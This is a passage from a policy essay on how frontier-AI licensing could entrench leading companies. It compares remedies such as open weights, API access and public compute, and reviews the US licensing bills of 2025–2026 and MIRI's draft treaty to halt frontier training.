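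Young, small companies and individual inventors gained most from the decree. Their citations of Bell's patents rose by 32%, against about 6% for everyone else, probably because large companies had always been able to make deals with Bell. The American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021) values the extra patents at up to $5.8 billion, assuming that nobody would have made any of these inventions without the decree. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, thought the lawsuit had allowed the commercial semiconductor industry to get started.

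In telecommunications, the market the government had sued over, Watzinger and colleagues found no increase after the decree, although 42% of the patents were in that field. Bell's local telephone companies bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. A start-up that used Bell's patents to build a better telephone would therefore have had almost no one to sell it to.

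Bell itself had suggested compulsory licensing in 1954, as a concession it could accept. Its investors seem to have agreed, because AT&T's shares beat the market by about 11% early that year, when officials and Bell's managers were discussing how to end the case. Bell also found a way to give away less. The free licences covered only patents published before the decree, and from 1955 Bell's pending applications spent unusually long in the patent office.

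An AI company could make a similar offer, sharing a model in return for a licence while keeping control of how products reach customers. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud service and owns the Android operating system. A competitor with a copy of Google's model would still need some of these to reach customers.

The comparison also has limits. A patent is already public, so Bell had to let others use its inventions but reveal very little, whereas a company that shares its weights gives up a secret it can't recover. Bell's profits were regulated, and it kept up its research spending after the decree. AI companies, by contrast, raise money on the hope of large profits, so a duty to give away every new model could well make them build fewer. A patent also lasted 17 years, long enough for a small company to learn about it and design a product, but a frontier model stays ahead for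 only a few months.

### Exemptions for open-weight models

The easiest way for a government to provide open access is to exempt open-weight models below a threshold from licensing. Anyone with suitable hardware can then use them, and the developer pays for training. However, users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

Exemptions of this kind already exist. The American review framework of August 2026 does not cover open models. The European Union's AI Act frees the makers of open models from some paperwork unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models above its computing threshold. Open models are widely used. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) cites hundreds of millions of downloads of models such as Meta's Llama 2, across more than 150 countries.

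But an exemption only permits companies to publish, and they may stop wanting to. Mark Zuckerberg, who had championed open models at Meta, wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". A government could go further and require licensed companies to publish their older models, much as the decree covered Bell's existing patents. In late 2026 this would achieve little, because a closed model published a year after its release would be worse than what people can already download. The best open model is currently about three months behind the best closed one, so a company would have to publish within about that time to help competitors, when most of the dangers that justified the licence would remain.

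### Access through an interface

A company can also let others use its model over the internet without sharing the weights. Vipra and Korinek suggest that regulators may need to treat the makers of the best models somewhat like public utilities, with reasonable prices and equal access rights for users. Businesses that build on a model would pay for what they use, and the developer would lose the revenue it could have earned by charging more.

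Equal terms matter because the leading companies compete with their own customers. A company that sells a coding assistant could keep its best model for that product, or charge the makers of rival assistants more. An access duty would prevent this. It would do much less for a company that wants to build a rival model, since the leading developers' terms of service generally forbid customers to train competing models on their models' outputs. A regulator could void those terms and allow this kind of training, known as distillation. This would help entrants considerably, but the copied model might have the original's abilities without its safeguards.

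A duty of equal access could also conflict with releasing models cautiously. A strict rule would have stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos to selected organisations first. If the rule allowed refusals on safety grounds, a company could use safety as a pretext for turning away a competitor. None of the American measures of 2026 includes such a duty.

### Publicly funded computing power

Governments can pay for the chips that entrants lack. The recipients are usually academics and start-ups, and no company has to reveal its secrets. The main danger is that somebody trains a harmful model on publicly funded chips. Dennis and colleagues point out that cloud providers could check what kind of work their customers are running and can withdraw access.

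In the invented example at the start, this remedy helps the company at the frontier most. The company facing both a six-month wait and a 30% risk of refusal could expect $360 million in revenue against costs of $520 million. Free computing power worth $160 million, about a third of the cost of its model, would let it break even. Access to another developer's model through an interface would hardly change its expected revenue or costs.

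Existing public computing schemes are far too small to support competitors to the leading AI companies. The United States has a National AI Research Resource for academic researchers, and the EU funds supercomputers through its EuroHPC programme. Isambard-AI in Bristol, the largest machine in Britain's AI Research Resource, opened in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. Many research groups share the machine, which has about 1/3,700 of the world's AI computing capacity, measured in H100s. India had about 38,000 chips in its national scheme by the end of 2025 and rented them out for less than a dollar an hour. A developer there can train a respectable model for Indian languages, but probably not one that competes with Claude or GPT.

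Most of these schemes are in rich countries. Dennis and colleagues warn that the schemes may widen the gap between countries even as they narrow the gap between universities and large companies at home.

### Safety tools and test results

Safety technology is easier to share, because a competitor that uses it makes everyone a little safer. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) gives the example of Volvo, which invented the modern three-point seat belt in 1959 and let other carmakers use the patent for free. The paper cites estimates that the design has saved at least 250,000 lives in the United States alone.

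For AI, the equivalent would be test software, methods and results. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) argues that giving other countries' government testing institutes early access to the British and American institutes' tools and findings would prevent duplicated work. Governments pay for most of this material, and some of it is in use. Britain's AI Security Institute has published its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to download. An international network of institutes has run joint tests since 2024. Kenya is the only African country among its ten members.

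Test results are more sensitive than software, because a detailed report on how a model helped plan an attack is useful to attackers. An institute could share the method and overall score but withhold the details.

Shared tests reduce an entrant's cost of getting a licence, but not its cost of building a model. They could also help entrants get a licence sooner if the regulator accepted another country's results, much as drug regulators let generic makers rely on the original company's trials. This might help entrants more than free software would, since delay can cost them more than fees do.

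### Benefit-sharing between countries

Dennis and colleagues distinguish three things that leading countries could share with others: the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and money. A separate paper, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), proposes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would buy or develop AI systems and distribute them to people the market serves badly. Member states and development programmes would pay for it.

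*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), the proposal modelled on the nuclear treaty, sets out the most complete bargain. The states that gain most from AI would pay for benefit-sharing. The recipients, mainly poorer countries, would help write the terms and could choose among subsidised use of frontier models, help adapting them, computing power reserved for running them, training for local staff, and cash. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and software.

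O'Keefe recognizes that a country might accept chips and weights, then leave the agreement and keep them. He therefore argues that benefit-sharing has to be "simultaneously empowering to recipient states and robust to their defection", but he does not claim to know how to do both. Benefits that the giver can switch off are the safest to share, but they also leave the recipient most dependent. Nobody expected to switch off a reactor from abroad, so the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of peaceful technology did not raise this problem, but it still disappointed many countries.

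*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes benefit-sharing as a way to attract countries that are behind the frontier, and notes that it may also suit leading states that want a larger share of the world market. That commercial interest is perhaps the best reason to expect any benefit-sharing to happen. In July 2025 Trump ordered a programme to promote exports of American AI, and China has offered free AI to developing countries. Both governments want other countries to use their technology, but this does not mean they want those countries to develop their own.

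Funding for other countries' access to AI has so far been small. Dennis and colleagues report that the US export bank authorised less than $8 million in finance for foreign buyers of American AI between January 2020 and September 2023. They also mention a $100 million programme for AI in Africa, which several governments and the Gates Foundation announced in 2023.

AI companies' commitments to share profits have weakened. O'Keefe and others proposed in 2019 that companies sign a "Windfall Clause", promising to give away part of any extremely large profits. OpenAI had a similar arrangement, which capped investors' returns and gave the rest to its non-profit parent, but it removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025. Countries have made no agreement like the one proposed in "Chips for Peace".

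Falling prices alone would not make duties to share access unnecessary. In early 2025, moderate use of a leading model through its interface cost about $18 a month, which was 9% of average monthly income per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Even if the price fell to a tenth of that, a third of the world's population would still lack reliable internet access.

### Using a model and building one

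Most of these proposals help people use frontier AI, but few help them build it. Whether that matters depends on whether the concern is access or entrenchment. Dennis and colleagues think most people will almost certainly not need to develop their own systems to benefit. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, on grounds that include human rights and the luck of where a person is born. They treat this claim as separate from any right to a say in how the technology is governed. A single company serving the whole world for free could satisfy the claim, so theirs is an argument for access and not really one against entrenchment.

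The Fable and Mythos cut-off of June 2026 gives countries a good reason to build their own models rather than rely on access to foreign ones. Dennis and colleagues had warned the year before that a leading state could use such reliance to put pressure on others. They also say that most leading models work best in English, and that local developers are more likely to care about local diseases and crops.

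Model weights and training methods are the obvious things to share if the aim is to let others build, but sharing either can undo the restriction the licence was meant to impose. Supporters of open release reply that outsiders who can inspect a model will find its faults sooner, but opponents object that this also lets criminals inspect it. Some critics also doubt that openness weakens large companies, since a company can publish a model to draw developers towards its other products.

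Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Untangling AI Openness*, think both camps are wrong to treat openness as a single choice. They divide an AI system into eight components, each of which can be open to a different degree: computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), operating controls and records, applications, and the people involved. They worry that lawmakers who see only "open" and "closed" will tend towards prohibition, for example through licensing schemes that no open model could satisfy.

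A regulator could require a company to open its records and system prompts to outside inspection while letting it keep the model's weights secret. This would help people who want to check a model much more than people who want to compete with it. A new competitor needs computing power, data, methods, skilled staff or a set of weights to start from, which are the most expensive or most dangerous things to share.

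Dennis and colleagues point out that published training methods are of limited use to a developer without chips and data. A start-up in Nairobi would gain little from them, while a large company in China or the United States that already has thousands of chips could use them at once. Publishing methods therefore most helps the competitors already closest to the frontier, who may include those the licence was meant to slow down.

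| What is shared | Can the recipient use a frontier model? | Does it help to build the next one? | Can the giver take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface access | Yes | Only through distillation | Yes |
| Weights | Yes, with enough chips | Partly, as a starting point | No |
| Training methods | No | Yes, with enough chips | No |
| Chips | Only if the weights are available | Yes | No |
| Rented computing power | Only if the weights are available | Yes | Yes |
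| Money | Yes, by buying access | Yes, if someone will sell the inputs | Only future payments |

Rented computing power comes closest to reconciling competition with safety. An entrant can train its own model, and the owner of the data centre can still stop a dangerous run. For companies in the same country, this seems the most promising kind of open access, provided that a public body or several competing cloud companies own the machines.

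A duty to share access is less satisfactory between countries, because whoever can stop a dangerous training run can also stop a competitor's. Dennis and colleagues mention a shared pool of computing power, like CERN, the particle physics laboratory that European states run together. No single member could easily shut the others out. But the members would still need a US export licence to build the pool in Malaysia or Brazil with Nvidia chips.

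## Licensing bills and a draft treaty from 2025 and 2026

By December 2026, the MONITOR Act, the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act had been introduced in Congress, and each would let the US government block a dangerous frontier model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*, written for the newsletter Transformer. Only MONITOR would create what they call a "full-on licensing regime", in which every advanced model needs approval before release. A 2025 bill would require testing but give officials no power to act on the results.

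| Bill | Who tests | Can officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Department of Energy | Only if the developer refuses to take part |
| FRONTIER Act, revised November 2026 | Independent organisations | Yes, if the model is dangerous |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Independent organisations | Yes, and each model needs approval first |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Yes, if the model seems unacceptably dangerous |

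### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025

In September 2025, U.S. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who had called for licences in 2023, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would cover any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. The developer would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Anyone who released a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day.

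The bill sets no standard for models to meet. The department would report the risks it found and recommend safeguards, but a developer that had cooperated could release a model with terrible test results. This is closer to registration with a compulsory test than to a licence. Delays could still be a problem for a new entrant. The department has 90 days to set up the programme but no deadline for testing a model, and the bill leaves open whether a developer counts as taking part in the programme while it waits for a test. If officials decided that it didn't, they could hold up its model for months. The bill provides no appeal and doesn't mention fees.

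The bill gives small companies no exemption or lighter duties. A penalty of $1 million a day would use up a year's revenue in fifty days for a company that earns $50 million a year, but would take more than thirteen years to do so for one that earns $5 billion. The bill also counts anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system as its developer, so a start-up that retrained a very large open-weight model might have to join the programme even if it spent little on training. Publishing the weights of a covered model counts as deploying it, so open developers have the same duties as closed ones.

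The threshold would be hard to change. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. At the rates of progress given in Salvador's *Certified Safe*, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $38 million by 2028. Smaller companies would cross the threshold each year, and the department could not exempt them on its own.

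The bill's sunset clause ends the programme after seven years unless Congress renews it, but the ban on releasing a model without taking part in the programme would remain law. A court would probably treat the ban as no longer in effect, though adding a line to the bill would remove any doubt.

A more serious weakness is that the programme is meant to lead to a permanent framework. Within 360 days, the Energy Secretary would have to recommend one, including "licensing requirements", and update the recommendation every year. Congress could then replace the temporary programme with permanent licensing long before the seven years were up. The department would also have to develop options for government control of superintelligence, including nationalisation, which would end competition at the frontier.

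Unusually, the bill lists a significant erosion of economic competition among the harms to test for. This refers to harm done by an AI system, and the bill does not require anyone to check whether the testing programme itself reduces competition.

### Company size in the FRONTIER Act

The Republican congressman Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, with the Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. Trahan released a revised version in November, but Obernolte has not formally signed on to it. The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) again sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, but then sorts developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

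| Developer | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety plan |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Assessment by a licensed verifier of whether its safeguards are adequate |

A developer falls into a group only if it exceeds both amounts. A start-up that had spent $3 billion on a frontier model and sold almost nothing would be in neither group. Once it became large, it would have at least 90 days to publish a safety plan and hire an auditor. These provisions would help entrants considerably by letting them reach the frontier and earn money before the heavier duties began. Representative Scott Franklin, another cosponsor, said the bill focused on only a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin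 offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But a rich newcomer with no sales could build something dangerous under lighter supervision than Google would face.

The Commerce Department would review the thresholds at least every two years, and could raise them but never lower them. This would protect small companies from a problem with the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which would cover more of them as costs fall. It would also prevent the department from extending the rule to cheaper models when they eventually gain the dangerous capabilities of more expensive ones.

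The July text is less favorable to followers that are already very large. A developer's safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but the text doesn't specify whether to count all the benefits or only those that existing models don't provide. If assessors counted only the additional benefits, a follower would find this test much harder to pass, because customers could already use the leader's model. The Civil Aeronautics Board turned away airlines for much the same reason.

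Another definition excludes risks from information that the public can already get, but only if it comes from "a source other than a foundation model". A company behind the leaders therefore could not use this exclusion even if Claude had been giving the same answer for months. This limit makes sense for safety, because otherwise each careless release would excuse the next. But it is stricter than the draft industry standard for jailbreaks, which gives a low score to anything that widely available tools can already do.

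Publishing a model's weights can count as a "substantial modification" that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that offers a model through its own servers might therefore need to assess it again before letting people download it.

The July bill would also let the Commerce Department suspend a model by emergency order, according to *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption* (Whitford, 2026). The November revision added a category of catastrophic risk for AI that improves itself, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The revision still has no binding federal safety standards, which makes it the least prescriptive of the three bills.

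### Approval before release in the MONITOR Act

Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to his news release, which Targeted News Service carried. Hashim and colleagues think the act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's approach to model releases. It would at least make the requirement clear to entrants, who now have to guess whether a White House request is really voluntary.

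The harm to entrants would depend mostly on how long approval took. The company in the invented example at the start expects revenue of $700 million if it can sell at once, and spends $520 million on its model and licence. If approval were certain, it could wait 5.8 months and still break even. With a 90% chance of approval, it could wait only 3.7 months. If someone else paid the full $20 million cost of the licence, the 5.8 months would grow by about three weeks. A firm three-month deadline would be worth more to this company than a free licence.

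The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, a Senate bill from the previous Congress, would have created a safety review office in the Commerce Department. It also stated that new requirements should not bar new entrants. This general assurance gives an applicant waiting for a decision very little to enforce in court, and a deadline or a right of appeal would protect the applicant better.

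### Government evaluators in the SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed. Maloy is a Republican, so this is the only one of the three bills with backing from both parties. Government evaluators would work inside the AI companies and test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards. The sponsors also promise due process and "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

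The loophole that worried Salvador favours incumbents, and testing models before internal use would close it. But evaluators who spent years inside Anthropic or OpenAI might come to see those companies' methods as the normal way to make a model safe. A newcomer with a different method would then have to explain more to them, even if nobody had lobbied against it.

The Institute for Security and Technology suggested in its notes on OpenAI's June proposal that government testing could be faster and more independent than private testing while there are only about five frontier companies. That argument weakens with each new company, because a sixth developer would need its own team of evaluators and might have to wait for officials to recruit one.

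Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the bill's biggest problem because AI is advancing so fast. But the delay would give new entrants time to prepare.

None of the three bills overrides stronger state laws. This is a recent change, since a draft that senators were negotiating in September would have combined a power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In a draft statute, former Trump adviser Dean Ball argues for an override on the grounds that a patchwork of state rules impedes competition, especially for start-ups and open-source developers. But the effect on competition largely depends on who the state laws cover, and California's SB 53,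 for instance, exempts start-ups from its main duties.

### How a limit on growth could freeze the ranking

The SAFE draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's evaluation office, require companies to set and follow limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs used to develop them. Hashim and colleagues say this would effectively let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. They call the draft the first bill to directly address the pace of development.

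Its effect on competition depends on whether each company gets its own limit. Suppose a leader uses four times as much computing power for a training run as its follower, and the follower could quadruple its use each year. CAISI might forbid any company to more than double its use in a year, or it might set one ceiling for all companies, starting at the leader's level and doubling each year.

| Year | Leader | Follower, if no company may more than double | Follower, under a common ceiling |
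|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| After one year | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| After two years | 16 | 4 | 16 |

If every company has the same maximum growth rate, the leader stays four times ahead for as long as the rule lasts. A common ceiling lets the follower catch up in two years, while the leader grows as fast as it would under the growth-rate limit. The ceiling also fits the purpose better if the main danger comes from capabilities nobody has seen before. A follower that grows quickly may still handle known dangers carelessly, but ordinary testing addresses that better than a growth limit.

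The draft has companies "specify" limits and "adhere" to them, which suggests a separate limit for each company. CAISI could give looser limits to companies behind the frontier, and Congress could ensure this by requiring CAISI to set limits relative to the frontier.

### Private verifiers

FRONTIER and MONITOR both rely on independent verification organisations, which would check developers in place of government testers. Ball proposed a version of this idea that would be voluntary for developers in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would authorise and oversee private bodies that certify developers, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

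For an entrant, a voluntary certificate is much better than a licence, because the company can launch without the certificate. The company in the invented example could start selling at once and would be willing to enter if it expected lawsuits and insurance to cost less than $200 million. But an incumbent with a certificate would have protection in court that a newcomer lacked, and cautious business customers might buy only certified models. Companies might therefore need a certificate to make large sales, even though the law did not require one.

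Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that supports the verifier approach, and wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers". He argues that fixed rules can't keep up with AI, according to a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Such a market would help new entrants because a company refused by one verifier could apply to another, which it couldn't do if a single government office made the decision.

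The same choice would let a careless developer look for a lenient verifier. Critics of Anthropic's draft bill expected this, and credit rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate the mortgage bonds they were selling, and the agencies gave top ratings to many bonds that later collapsed. Three agencies had nearly the whole market, partly because the government officially recognised very few, and that recognition did little to make them independent of the banks.

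AI verifiers would have even fewer customers. With five very large developers, losing one client could cost the verification industry a fifth of its income, and a verifier with only two clients could lose half of its own. The July version of FRONTIER would therefore require verifiers to prove their independence from the AI industry. The Commerce Department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

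This rule gives verifiers a reason to be strict, perhaps especially with unfamiliar companies. A verifier could lose its licence for approving a newcomer's bad model but would face no similar penalty for delaying a good one. An earlier draft from June reduced this pressure by making verifiers immune from claims for losses caused by models they had audited, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. That immunity might have made them more lenient with both newcomers and careless incumbents.

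NetChoice, a technology industry group, complained that the audits in the June draft could put entrepreneurs' trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. NetChoice's members include some of the largest technology companies, but the concern is reasonable for a small developer whose verifier also works for its competitors. Safety groups supported the use of outside verifiers.

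Private verification thus mostly moves the danger of capture rather than removing it. An AI company would have less reason to win over the agency and more reason to win over its verifier, while verifiers would want to lobby the agency to keep out new competitors. The arrangement seems better for new AI companies than a single slow licensing office if the government licenses enough verifiers and publishes the standard they apply, but it is less clear that it is better for safety.

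### A draft treaty to halt frontier training

In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which fears that superhuman AI could cause human extinction, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. This draft treaty would stop frontier development through a coalition led by the United States and China, whereas the US bills would let development continue under supervision.

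The draft treaty puts the two countries in the lead because they have most of the world's AI computing power. Neither is likely to stop unless it can check that the other has stopped, so much of the draft covers verification, such as tracking chips and inspecting how data centres use them.

The draft forbids any training run above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the US bills. Developers would have to declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 and let inspectors monitor them. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a registered facility. The numbers fit together. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, and developers typically get around 40% of that in training, so a cluster of 16 manages

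16 × 0.4 × 10^15 = 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second

At that speed, it would take about 18 days to reach the lower limit of 10^22 and five years to reach the upper limit of 10^24. A small unregistered cluster therefore could not come close to training a forbidden model in a useful time. Britain's Isambard-AI, with 5,448 chips, could cross the upper limit in less than a week.

The draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the limits harder to enforce. This ban matters a lot to countries behind the frontier, because Chinese developers used better training methods to make up for their shortage of chips. A limit on computing power alone would still allow this.

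Other states would give up the right to build frontier models, let inspectors see their large chip clusters and restrict some research. They would keep access to existing AI applications considered safe, and could use chips in monitored facilities. They would also be protected from an AI disaster that began in someone else's laboratory, the benefit MIRI cares about most. The coalition would keep advanced chips from countries that did not join. Its members could sabotage or even attack facilities that were close to building a superintelligence, so a small country could not safely stay out.

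The halt has no end date and would last until the world could develop more advanced AI without the risks the draft was written to prevent. A fixed date would make little sense to someone who expects extinction, because nobody knows when the technical problems will be solved. But the states leading the coalition, which would also have the most advanced developers, would have great influence over any decision to restart. A country on the losing side would have no set date to demand a new vote. Non-nuclear states gave up that kind of leverage in 1995.

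### Whether a halt would preserve the lead

MIRI would probably reply to the charge of entrenchment that a halt also binds the leaders, who would lose more from it. American companies have spent far more on data centres than anyone else and would lose the future models those were meant to train. A developer in Brazil would lose the right to train models that it probably could not afford to train anyway. This is a strong reply to the comparison with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allowed five states to keep the weapons it forbade to others.

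Equal limits on new models would still leave companies with unequal models, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google trained their current ones before any halt. If these counted as safe enough to keep using, their owners would have something that no follower could legally build. An exemption for existing models normally loses its value quickly as newer models replace them, but under a halt it would keep its value.

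A ceiling on training compute at the level of today's best models would let followers catch up to those models. MIRI's draft treaty sets a far lower ceiling of 10^24 operations. If a leading model took 10^27 operations to train, a follower under that ceiling would need methods a thousand times more efficient to match it. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed every eight months, that would take ten halvings, or almost seven years. The draft would also ban much of the research that produces better algorithms.

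Open-weight models would considerably reduce the leaders' advantage, because the best ones are close behind the frontier and copies already exist around the world. If the coalition allowed people to keep running them, many countries could use a model almost as good as the leaders' without needing US permission. If it banned them as too dangerous, the gap between countries would immediately become much wider. For countries behind the frontier, the rules on existing open models could matter more than the limits on training.

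Whether the halt entrenches the leaders also depends on what would happen without it. If followers would have caught up within a few years, a halt keeps the leaders ahead for longer. If AI is about to automate its own development, the first company to do this might gain a permanent lead, and a halt would protect followers from a far larger gap. Hashim and colleagues reported in November 2026 that some people expected such automation as early as the following summer. Nobody can be sure which scenario is right, but MIRI's whole case for a halt assumes something close to the second, so its members can consistently deny that the treaty would entrench anyone.

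The length of the halt also affects how much of their lead the top companies would keep. After a one-year pause, they would restart with most of their chips and researchers, and everyone else would be about as far behind as before. After fifteen years, today's chips would be obsolete and many of the researchers would have left, so competition would resume on more equal terms, although the United States might still design the best chips.

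The treaty could reduce the advantage by lifting its limits in stages. Countries without a frontier model could resume training first, up to the level of models the coalition had already found safe. This would add little new capability to the world, but it would create more places to inspect, and the leaders would have to wait while others caught up.
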